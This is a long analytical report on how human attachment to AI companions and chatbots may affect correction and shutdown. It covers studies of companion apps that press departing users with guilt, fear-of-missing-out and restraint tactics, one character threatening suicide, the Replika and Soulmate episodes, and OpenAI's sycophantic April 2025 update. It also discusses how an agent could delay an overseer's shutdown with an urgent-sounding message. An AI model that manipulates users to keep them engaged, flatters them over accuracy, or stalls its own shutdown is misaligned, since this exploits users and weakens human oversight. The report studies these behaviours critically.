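Rossmy and colleagues studied correction rather than shutdown, examining whether people would be willing to punish a robot to change its behaviour. They built an insect-like walking robot with six legs and told 20 participants that it was learning to stay on a marked path. Whenever it strayed, participants had to punish it. They scolded it twice, then dazzled it twice with a flashlight, and after that had to start snapping off its legs. The robot trembled when they shone the light or touched its legs. It actually learned nothing and strayed at random.

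If a participant hesitated, the experimenter told them to continue or said that the robot needed the punishment to learn. The session ended after a third hesitation in the same round. No session ended this way while participants were scolding or dazzling the robot. Three ended when participants first had to break a leg, and the rest continued until the robot could no longer walk. Asking a question counted as hesitating, so some of these three participants may not have refused outright.

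In interviews afterwards, 12 people expressed sympathy for the robot and seven called the punishment cruel. But 11 had been reluctant to break the legs because they did not want to destroy the robot, and two worried about how they would look to the experimenter, including one who did not want to "come over as a sadist". Many also doubted that breaking legs would help. Only one person thought the robot had improved afterwards and six thought it had got worse, whereas ten had seen an improvement after the dazzling. Declining to apply a correction that appears to damage the system and teach it nothing is good judgment, whatever the person feels about the robot.

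Of the punishments, participants liked dazzling best. They described it as abstract, since it only meant pressing a button, and it left the robot able to walk. What troubled them most about it was the robot's wriggling. Their discomfort also tended to fade with practice. The share who laughed nervously fell from 68% in the first round of scolding to 21% in the second. They also shone the light for longer the second time, 12.5 seconds on average compared with 7.7. The punishments always came in the same order, each harsher than the last, so some of this may be due to participants getting used to the experiment as a whole.

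Rossmy and colleagues did not vary how likable the robot was, so they could not test whether people correct a charming robot less. They found that reluctance depended on the form of the correction. Retraining a chatbot is more like the flashlight than the broken legs. An engineer does it from a keyboard, it need not damage anything, and the model does not tremble. If affection impedes retraining, the resistance is more likely to come from users who notice afterwards that the chatbot has changed.

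## Companion chatbots that press users to stay when they say goodbye

Some commercial chatbots already object when people try to leave. A companion app offers its chatbot as a friend or partner, and some users say goodbye to it as they would to a person. According to Harvard's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), about 11% to 20% of users explicitly say goodbye, and on some apps more than half do after a long conversation. The article describes a working paper by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues, who studied how the apps reply to a goodbye and whether the reply keeps people talking.

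The researchers audited six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. A GPT language model played the user, making small talk for four exchanges and then sending a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers describe these farewells as real, although only the apps' replies were. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people sorted them by hand.

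PolyBuzz tried to keep the user from leaving in 59% of its replies to goodbyes, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a mental health and wellness app, never did. The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to 31%. The 374 manipulative replies fell into six types, whose shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

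| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | The chatbot mentions a selfie and offers to show it | 16% |
| Restraint | The chatbot grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 13% |
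| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if nobody had said it | 3% |

"Manipulative" is a strong word for some of these replies. The most common type was like "You're leaving already?", which a host might say to a guest out of politeness. On three of the apps, the researchers chose popular characters at random, so a character may have grabbed the user's arm as part of its role.

### The commercial motive

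De Freitas told Harvard that users who say goodbye are voluntarily signaling that they are about to leave, and that companies whose apps earn money from engagement are tempted to exploit that signal. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined how five companion apps make money. All five sell virtual currency and subscriptions, and one, HiWaifu, plays a full-screen video ad every time the user opens a chat. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had dated AI companions. One said arguments with her AI boyfriend quickly used up her free messages, after which she had to pay for more.

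With pricing like that, each extra message can be worth money. When a subscriber pays a flat fee, extra chat uses computing power the company pays for and brings in nothing directly, so the company's interest is in keeping the subscriber from cancelling.

This evidence doesn't prove that anyone designed the replies to keep users online. A model trained on human conversation could produce reluctant goodbyes without anyone intending it, and De Freitas's team leave open whether the behaviour comes from developers' instructions or from training. They take the absence of such replies from Flourish as support for the idea that an app's purpose shapes its behaviour. One app is weak evidence for that, but it does show that a chatbot can accept a goodbye without pressing the user to stay.

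### What the replies did

To find out whether the tactics work, the researchers built a companion chatbot, "Jessie", on GPT-4 and had 1,161 American adults chat with it for 15 minutes. Participants then had to say goodbye, knowing that they could stop or keep chatting after Jessie replied. Jessie replied with either a friendly farewell or one of five tactics, assigned at random. A button for ending the conversation then appeared, and participants could stay for up to ten more minutes.

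Harvard says all six tactics keep people longer, but the experiment did not test one of them, ignoring the goodbye. The other five all increased the time people stayed, the messages they sent and the words they wrote. The last column below comes from a separate experiment, in which different people rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that replied this way.

| Jessie's reply | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Extra words | Intention to quit (0–100) |
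|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 15.9 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 45.6 |
| Fear of missing out | 97.8 | 3.6 | 17.4 | 43.0 |
| Restraint | 63.3 | 1.6 | 16.1 | 73.8 |
| Pressure to respond | 55.1 | 1.5 | 13.8 | 60.2 |
| Premature exit | 43.1 | 1.0 | 10.5 | 47.9 |
| Emotional neglect | 41.7 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 70.0 |

The most quoted result is that manipulation increased engagement up to 14-fold. That figure refers to messages, and it is so high mainly because people who got an ordinary goodbye sent hardly any. The most effective tactic added about three messages and 82 seconds. These are still large effects by the usual standard, at 1.3 standard deviations for messages and one for time. The other four tactics increased time by 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations.

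Emotional manipulation may not have caused all of the extra replies. The ordinary goodbye ("Goodbye and take care") ended the conversation, while the manipulative messages invited a response. In the fear-of-missing-out condition, Jessie said she wanted to say one more thing, and people had to write back to learn what it was. No group received a harmless message that also invited a response, such as a question about their plans for the evening. Without that comparison, we can't separate the effect of manipulation from the ordinary habit of answering when spoken to.

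Participants also hadn't chosen to say goodbye. The experimenters told them to, so those who stayed for another minute didn't necessarily want to leave. Many did, however. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after Jessie's reply, and in 75% of them the participant said again that they were leaving.

### Curiosity, anger and politeness

After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers then ran a mediation analysis on these ratings, like the one in the Nao experiment.

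Curiosity helped to explain the extra time, messages and words after the fear-of-missing-out reply. Anger helped to explain the extra messages and words after every tactic, but not the extra time, which suggests that annoyed people sent an angry reply and then left. One person answered the restraint message with "Are you threatening me?" Neither guilt nor enjoyment helped to explain any of the three measures. When Jessie pleaded that she existed solely for the user, people became less curious about what she would say next, and this shortened their stay.

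A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the fear-of-missing-out reply with an ordinary goodbye after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The tactic raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment at about 57. This is better evidence about enjoyment because the researchers assigned the replies at random, so the comparison does not depend on the assumptions of a mediation analysis.

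Curiosity explains little of the effect, though. In the second experiment, it accounted for only six or seven extra seconds and about 0.3 of a message. If the tactic's total effect was about as large as in the first experiment, as the test statistics imply, reported curiosity explains less than a tenth of it. Perhaps people remember their curiosity poorly or replied without feeling much.

Politeness may well explain part of the rest. The questionnaire did not ask about it, but 43% of the 250 conversations contained a courteous or softened reply. After Jessie's pleas, one participant assured her, "You have been more than enough", though another wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Some people offered to come back later even when Jessie grabbed them by the arm. The polite replies fit the suspicion that participants in the iCat experiment were waiting for the robot to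 finish talking rather than sparing it.

A chatbot can hold people's attention when they say goodbye without becoming more enjoyable to talk to. This weakens the case for blaming likability whenever someone is slow to stop a system. It doesn't rule likability out, because every participant talked to the same chatbot, Jessie, and nobody asked how much they liked her. People who were already fond of her might have found the same words harder to resist.

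### Longer relationships

De Freitas (2026) argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that a chatbot which acts hurt at a goodbye triggers the urge to look after someone in distress. A user who relies on it for comfort then has two reasons to stay, so the tactics should work better the more attached the user is. Nobody has tested this prediction yet, and existing results give it little support, because the emotional neglect reply is the plainest appeal for care and had the smallest effect on all three measures. But Jessie was a stranger to the participants, and few people feel responsible for a stranger after 15 minutes. Lengthening the chat from 5 to 15 minutes made no difference in the second experiment, though this is weak evidence about users who have had a companion for many months.

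Trials reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) suggest that attachment can grow while enjoyment fades. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults were assigned to talk to a language model every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues adjusted the model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user or avoid one. At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4. People's sadness when conversations ended grew by about two points a week on average, and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of that growth came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. If this pattern holds for commercial companions, users' enjoyment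 of a chatbot will be a poor predictor of how hard they find it to leave.

### When the tactics backfire

The ratings of intention to quit come from an experiment in which 1,137 people read a two-line exchange with a fictional app. Replies that used restraint or emotional neglect made them much more inclined to stop using the app, warn others about it and hold the company liable. The fear-of-missing-out reply made no significant difference to any of these. Participants only imagined what they would do, and real users may be more forgiving or may forget. Still, the fear-of-missing-out reply kept people longest and harmed the company least, whereas pleading gained little time and put people off, so a company that cared only about engagement would keep the first and drop the second.

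De Freitas says in an interview with Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting the fear-of-missing-out tactic. They did rate it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, so they seem to have noticed something without minding it much. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which announces a talk by De Freitas on the research, reports a newer finding that curiosity is less likely to make people stay when they perceive a manipulative intent. Its figure for the audit, over one-third of replies, is consistent with the original 37.4%.

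### Leaving a chat and shutting down a system

Ending a chat is a much smaller act than shutting down an AI system. The user can reopen the app a minute later, the companion loses nothing, and the decision affects nobody else. Jessie had no fault that gave people a reason to leave, and they lost only time by staying. They could stay for up to 600 seconds, but those who saw the most effective tactic averaged 98, so at most about one in six of that group stayed the full ten minutes. The experiments therefore show that a system's words can delay a person's exit, usually briefly, but not that they can stop someone who has decided to shut the system down for safety reasons.

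Deleting a companion app is slightly closer to shutting down an AI system than saying goodbye is. Rauh and colleagues told each of the five apps they tested that they were going to unsubscribe and delete it. Nomi begged them not to go, Replika and Linky asked why, and HiWaifu's character made a mildly reproachful remark and walked away. Paradot sent only a picture of the character with a blank expression. These were single replies to researchers who weren't attached to the characters, so they show how the apps may react to a final departure but not whether the reaction persuades users to stay.

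Two of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed described leaving a companion they cared about. One had decided to delete Replika after an exam, and its farewell "made me second-guess everything". The other wanted to break up with a jealous character on Character.AI, which said it would kill itself if she left. Both relationships ended anyway, and the threat left the second woman afraid to try another. When the first woman logged in again several years later, her companion said it had missed her. Chen and Hiniker recruited some participants because they had posted about their experiences, so we can't infer from these cases how often people stay.

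An overseer would usually stop a model from a control panel without announcing it in the chat, so a plea there wouldn't delay her. The risk is greater when she supervises an AI agent by exchanging messages with it. If she is about to stop it and it writes that it has just found something important, she may well read on, and sometimes she would be right to. Judging by these experiments, that message would probably delay her longer than begging would, even if she didn't like the agent.

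## Replika and Soulmate in 2023: a companion changed and a companion closed

The people who talked to Jessie chose when to leave, but in 2023 two companies changed or closed companion apps that people were still using. In February, Luka, the American company that runs Replika, stopped its chatbots from engaging in erotic role-play, then restored the feature for existing users seven weeks later. The app Soulmate closed in the autumn.

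### What Replika removed

Replika users design a companion and can pay to make it their romantic partner. Tong (2023), in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, reports an annual subscription price of $69.99 and cites figures from Replika's maker, Luka, of two million users and 250,000 paying subscribers. According to Motherboard, Luka's advertisements for the paid version promised "spicy selfies". In 2021, some users complained that their companions made unwanted sexual advances, in some cases after the users had said they were underage.

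On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to stop processing the data of users in Italy. According to the order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), Replika did not check users' ages and gave unsuitable replies even to users who said they were minors. Luka complied by blocking the app in Italy. The order did not require Luka to remove erotic role-play, but at about the same time, users elsewhere found, without warning from Luka, that their companions now turned down sexual suggestions with lines like "Let's do something we're both comfortable with."

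*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes the removal as Luka's response to the order. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, told Tong that the removal had nothing to do with the order or investors, and that she had felt the need to set safety and ethical standards. The timing suggests that the order had some influence, but it did not require Luka to change the app outside Italy. On either account, the removal was a correction, because Luka had decided that its chatbots were doing something they should not do.

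### How users reacted

One subscriber, Travis Butterworth, had "married" his companion, Lily Rose, in the app. He told Tong that she was now "a shell of her former self". Another said, "The person I knew is gone."

To measure the reaction more widely, De Freitas and colleagues collected all 12,793 posts from January and February 2023 in Reddit communities with "replika" in their names. They used software to classify the tone of each post and searched for particular words and phrases.

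| | Before 3 February | From 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts mentioning a refund (total) | 3 | 321 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems (total) | 4 | 63 |

People posted four times as much after the change, so the raw counts exaggerate how much the mood worsened. The share of negative posts still rose clearly, by about 11 percentage points, and the rise lasted for most of the month. Over the same weeks of 2022, the share fell by about one point.

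Posts about refunds outnumbered posts about mental health by five to one, which suggests that many users were complaining as customers about losing a feature they had paid for. But when the researchers read 100 posts that the software had classified as sad, 60 linked the sadness to changes in the user's Replika and 40 to losing it completely. Some users were distressed enough that Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. The posts came from 3,784 people, though, and people who post about an app are probably more invested in it than most of its users.

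*Ethical Tensions in Human-AI Companionship* (2024) analyses the dispute as three conflicts: companionship against alienation, users' autonomy against the provider's control, and usefulness against ethics. According to Lai's summary of the study in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), users equated the removal with their companion's death and felt betrayed. The betrayal may matter more for oversight than the grief, because it is directed at the company and so gives users someone to fight.

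### Why a change can feel like a death

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the reaction to identity discontinuity, the perception that a companion is no longer the same individual. They draw on research suggesting that people judge whether someone is still the same person more by morality and personality than by memory. A Replika that remembers its user's life but now responds coldly may therefore seem like a stranger.

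They first tested whether losing a companion differs from losing any good product. They asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things no longer existed and to rate their reactions on 100-point scales. Users expected to be about as disappointed at losing their favourite app as at losing their Replika (75 for both). But they expected to mourn the Replika more (64) than the app or any other product, though less than a pet (75). The researchers recruited them through Replika's official forums, with Kuyda's help, so these were probably devoted users.

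In an experiment, 320 users of various companion apps imagined an update to their companion. Half imagined that it stayed the same, and the rest that it lost interest in deep conversation and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that the company would let them go back to the original. The table shows how much they expected to mourn, out of 100.

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to go back |
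|---|---|---|
| Companion stays the same | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option to go back reduced mourning for a cold companion by about 12 points, but mourning was still far higher than among people whose companion had not changed. The option increased mourning in that second group, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference.

A further experiment with 302 users tested updates that improved the companion, since anyone might regret an update that makes a product worse. Users expected to mourn only slightly more if their companion became better at understanding language (21) than if it stayed the same (14). They expected to mourn much more (40) if it could talk to thousands of other people at once and was in love with over 600 of them, although they agreed this version was technically more capable.

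A developer therefore can't count on users to welcome a correction just because it improves the system. Their reaction seems to depend on whether it changes how the companion treats them. Fixing a chatbot's arithmetic should upset few people, but making it less flattering or less willing to play along could upset many. Developers of companions are likely to need to correct both of these behaviours.

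None of these experiments gave people a safety reason for the update or asked whether they would try to get it reversed. De Freitas reports more direct evidence about wanting a reversal from a later comparison of Reddit posts about the Replika change and ChatGPT's switch to GPT-5. Replika users expressed more sadness and talked more of total loss. In both cases, users who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to long for its former state. This is only a correlation, but we would expect it if attachment were behind some of the demand for a reversal.

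### What Luka restored, and for whom

On 24 March 2023, Kuyda announced that anyone who had signed up before 1 February could switch back to the earlier version. She wrote that the only way to make up for some users' loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". People who had joined later would not get erotic role-play, and Luka would build a separate app for romantic relationships.

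According to *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*, a Reuters report, Kuyda said the next day that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back. Butterworth was one of them. The figure is weak evidence that few people missed the old version, because only a day had passed and many eligible accounts were probably inactive. A count a few months later would have been much more informative. If all two million users were eligible, 2% would be 40,000 people, equal to about a sixth of the number of paying subscribers.

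Kuyda's public explanation was that users had been hurt. Luka also had money at stake. At the annual price, 250,000 subscriptions bring in about $17 million a year, and Replika's former head of AI, Artem Rodichev, told Tong that the company had put more emphasis on sexual content once it realised this could increase subscriptions. Kuyda disputed his claim that Replika had lured users with promises of sex. Luka had both reasons to favour the same users, since the most attached were often paying customers. In a survey of 101 Replika users by De Freitas and colleagues, those with lifetime subscriptions felt closer to their companions than those who paid monthly or yearly.

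A week after the announcement, Luka asked the Garante to lift its order. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the final decision in the case, lists the measures Luka cited in support. One was that it had restricted sexual conversations to users who were active on 1 February. Luka had described this same arrangement to its users as a restoration. Both descriptions were accurate, since the correction still applied to everyone who joined later.

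The extent to which the exemption weakened oversight depends on what the correction was meant to fix. If it was meant to stop users from becoming sexually or romantically dependent on a chatbot, the exemption went to the people most likely to be dependent already. If it was meant to protect children, the exemption went to people who had joined before Luka checked anyone's age. Some of them may have been minors, although paying by card would have screened out many. The Debrief describes a study of 29 people in romantic relationships with their Replikas, the youngest of whom was 16.

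The users who protested also had a good case. The Garante had objected to missing age checks and an inadequate privacy policy, and Luka could have fixed both without changing the companions of consenting adults. On this view, the February change was too broad, and the protest narrowed it. But Luka was slow to fix the underlying problem. In 2025, the Garante found that a child could still sign up with a false date of birth and then enter the real one in the profile without losing access. The Garante announced a €5 million fine in its press release *AI*, and an appeal was pending.

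Luka treated Italy differently. In June 2023, it promised the Garante that users there would not be able to have sexual conversations once the service reopened, even in a paid romantic version. Italian users had presumably been as attached to their companions as users elsewhere, but Luka needed the regulator's permission to operate in Italy, while in other countries it mainly needed to keep its customers.

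### Soulmate closes

Some Replika users moved to Soulmate after the February change, and Futurism reports that some of them stayed even after Replika restored erotic role-play. They lost a companion for a second time when Soulmate shut down, after giving its users about a week's notice.

Jaime Banks, who studies human communication at Syracuse University, began surveying Soulmate users within days of the news. About 60 of them described what the closure meant to them, and Banks published the results in *Deletion, departure, death* (2024). One user, Mike, told her, "I feel like I'm losing the love of my life", according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* The Syracuse University iSchool reports that a few people were merely disappointed, while others were deeply distraught and turned to online forums for support.

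Users described the loss of their companion as deletion, departure or death. Lai explains that how they coped depended on whether they thought of the companion as a person, an idea, data, a platform or just a function. Those who thought it was portable tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it was bound to the app grieved for it as irrevocably dead.

Futurism describes a user of each kind. When Mike Hepp learned of the closure, he asked his companion, Sam, a series of questions, which he used to build an imitation of Sam on another app. A woman named Coyote asked her companion, Allur, whether she should recreate him elsewhere. The chatbot told her not to, and she held a farewell ritual the day before the app closed.

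Banks's study shows the range of reactions well, but it does not show how common each one was, because people who were indifferent to Soulmate had little reason to fill in a survey about losing it. She also did not set out to test whether users could have kept the app open.

Attached users might partly undo a shutdown, without persuading anyone to reverse it, by recreating their companion on another app. They can copy the character's name, history and manner, but not the original model. The copy may well be safe if the fault was in the model, but a fault in the character, such as encouraging the user to avoid other people, may carry over.

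### When attachment becomes an obstacle

Users' grief over Soulmate seems to have been at least as deep as over Replika, yet it did not keep the app running. Strength of feeling therefore can't determine whether users get a shutdown or a correction reversed. Lai uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (abandoning a service) and voice (staying and trying to change it). Replika's users could do either, and both would hurt Luka because it still wanted their subscriptions. Soulmate's users had little leverage, since a company that is closing its app has already accepted losing its customers.

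Replika's users could also ask for something easy to provide. Luka still had the earlier version and could offer it as an option within weeks, whereas keeping Soulmate open would have meant running a service indefinitely. With only two cases, which differ in many other ways, we can't tell how much each of these differences mattered. But the cases suggest that attachment is most likely to obstruct a correction when the provider can cheaply reverse it and would lose money by refusing.

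A more recent case in China fits this pattern. Sixth Tone reports that rules banning services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships" took effect on 15 July 2026. That day, Alibaba's Qwen shut down its companion features, and ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app. Many users were attached to these characters, but the companies could not have kept the features just to please them. Attachment did not stop the change, though it affected how people experienced it and perhaps how much time Doubao gave them.

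Attachment can make a shutdown painful even when it cannot prevent it. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) argues that ending a companion is often essential, and that it becomes traumatic when a company cuts people off without helping them through the transition. A forum summary of the paper, *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, adds that people keep trying to recover a companion when they are unsure whether it has really gone. Replika's users faced similar uncertainty for seven weeks, not knowing why their companions had changed or for how long. In the experiment, the option to go back reduced the grief people expected to feel, but it also gives users a reason to keep asking for the old version, which is a problem if that version was unsafe.

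Users' attachment can also be the reason for a shutdown. Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe — and actually shut it down* describes two founders who ran a small chatbot called Iris Winter. Some users were close to homelessness or talked of harming themselves, and a few chatted with it incessantly. The founders closed the bot because they worried that these people were becoming dependent on it. The founders had far less revenue to lose than Luka did.

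## April 2025: an over-agreeable ChatGPT update passes its release checks

Luka found it hard to keep a correction in place because its customers were attached to their companions. With ChatGPT, likability mattered before release. In April 2025, OpenAI released a faulty update largely because the people who tried it liked it, and began withdrawing it four days later.

The fault in GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, was sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI published two explanations within days of withdrawing the update. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short, and the software developer Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the release process in detail. In both, OpenAI is describing its own mistake, though the second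 is frank about who ignored what.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI started rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI found that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Bloomberg reported a test, retold in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness when someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

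OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days, but OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even a brief fault could reach many of them.

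### How the update passed each check

OpenAI trains updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. According to OpenAI, the signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

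User ratings probably contributed to the fault, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither of its accounts describes retraining the model without the ratings. The system prompt may also have contributed. Willison published the versions from before and after the Sunday fix, and the earlier one instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote at the time that the original system message had unintended effects. OpenAI's longer account mentions the prompt only as a quick remedy.

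The finished model then went through four kinds of check. Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. None of OpenAI's release evaluations measured sycophancy.

Expert testers also spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, though OpenAI staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. Some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

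A poor result on the safety evaluations could block a launch, but these evaluations mostly tested what a malicious user could do with the model, rather than whether it would overpraise an ordinary user's business plan. OpenAI was also developing tests for faults such as deception, but used them mainly to track progress, not to block releases.

Finally, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. These users seemed to like the update.

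Although the testers were uneasy about the model, its metrics were good. OpenAI launched it "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model" and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI therefore treated users' approval as evidence of quality in training, in the A/B test and in the decision to launch. This made the A/B test a poor check on the training, because a model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should also earn more of them in a test, whether or not its answers have improved. OpenAI gave less weight to the testers' doubts, which did not depend on user ratings.

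The doctor in the earlier example skims an AI assistant's summaries because she likes the assistant. OpenAI's decision-makers instead treated other people's liking for the model as a measure of its quality, so even a reviewer who disliked the model could have made the same mistake.

### How a reward can favour flattery

A small invented example shows how this can go wrong in training. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to check a household budget that contains a serious error. The chatbot can point out the error, or it can say that the budget looks excellent. The correct answer scores 1 for accuracy and the wrong one scores 0. Approval is the share of users who would give the answer a thumbs-up, say 0.3 for the correction and 0.9 for the praise. The reward adds the two, with a weight w on approval:

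reward = accuracy + w × approval

| Weight on approval (w) | Plain correct answer | Flattering wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| 1.5 | 1.45 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.80 |

The flattering answer scores higher than the correct one once w is greater than 1 / (0.9 − 0.3), or about 1.67. Suppose w starts at 1 and engineers consider two changes, each of which raises it by 0.5. With either change alone, the correct answer still scores higher, so both changes pass when engineers test them separately. Together they raise w to 2, and training starts to favour the flattering answer. OpenAI suspects that something similar happened in April, although its real reward signals were surely more complicated.

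The accuracy score only helps if the grader can tell a right answer from a wrong one. If someone asks whether to leave her job or whether a friend has treated her badly, the grader may give a frank reply and a flattering one the same score. Any positive weight on approval then favors the flattering reply. We should therefore expect sycophancy to be worst in personal matters, where the grader has no correct answer to check against.

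Some evidence from Anthropic fits this. In 2026, in a passage that Willison quotes, the company reported using an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy in conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier checked, among other things, whether Claude held its position when challenged and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These figures don't show that a reward for approval caused the behaviour. People may argue back more on these two subjects, or the classifier may be worse at distinguishing sycophancy from tact there.

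Ratings are even less reliable because users can give them before they discover a mistake. If ChatGPT praises a user's bad budget, the user can give a thumbs-up at once and may not discover the error until the money runs out. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of or come to regret, but it would do less about a chatbot that keeps someone content for years by never telling her that she is wrong.

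### Late detection, quick correction

The April update's likability delayed the detection of its fault, but there is no sign that it hindered the correction. Users' approval outweighed the one hint of trouble that OpenAI had before launch, so the fault reached the public. OpenAI noticed within three days and had undone the update within about five. Neither of its accounts mentions anyone asking for the flattering version back, and in the first it thanks the users who spoke up. At Replika, users pressed the company to reverse a correction, whereas here their complaints helped to bring one about.

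I think that is right about these five days, but the conditions for a rollback were unusually favourable. Users had not had time to become attached to the new version. OpenAI still had the old one, and restoring it took away nothing that users had had a week earlier. The flattery was also so blatant that people complained. A version with milder flattery might have passed the same checks, drawn few complaints and stayed in use.

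The correction was also only partial. It removed the latest increase in sycophancy but left the rest of GPT-4o's personality in place. GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 (Silberling, 2026, *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*). OpenAI may have changed the model again after the rollback, so this is not a direct measurement of the version it restored. Users were ready to give up the extra flattery after a few days, but this is weak evidence of how they would react to losing the model itself. OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025 and restored it after users objected (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*).

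It is also unclear why an update that did well in the A/B test drew so many complaints. The same people may have enjoyed the praise at first and later found it cloying or unsettling. Or most people may have liked it throughout, while a minority disliked it enough to protest. OpenAI published no figures that would settle this. A longer A/B test would have caught the fault if people changed their minds, but if most people stayed happy, the average would still have looked good. In that case, OpenAI would have needed to read the conversations and look for harm.

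### Release checks since then

In its longer account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. Under that rule, the testers' unease could have stopped the April update.

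The version of OpenAI's Model Spec in force in April 2025 already discouraged sycophancy, but this didn't help because no release check tested for it. Under the version released in October 2026, the model should not say what it thinks people want to hear (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). The same version includes a warning that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where its abilities are most needed (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model should also support attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

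OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, show less clearly whether the tests have caught up. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card for the models that became ChatGPT's new defaults, has no section on sycophancy. Its closest test is for emotional reliance, in which simulated users try to draw the model into bad replies over a long conversation. The larger of the two new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, followed OpenAI's policies in 96.1% of its replies, compared with 98.9% for its predecessor. OpenAI does not treat the drop as statistically significant. The test is useful, but it could miss a model that flatters people without making them dependent on it.

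The same card describes a decision similar to the one in April 2025. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell significantly, from 96.7% to 90.1%. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that undesirable replies had not increased in online tests and that it would investigate the disparity. OpenAI again gave more weight to a good result from live use than to a warning from elsewhere. The live evidence was better this time because OpenAI was looking for bad replies rather than asking whether users were pleased. The simulations were also deliberately harder than ordinary use.

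OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes new alignment evaluations that can block even wide internal use of a model. It also states that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. The alignment chapter covers whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users about its coding or a broken search tool, but it has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may well run sycophancy tests without publishing them, in which case outsiders cannot check whether it has kept its promise.

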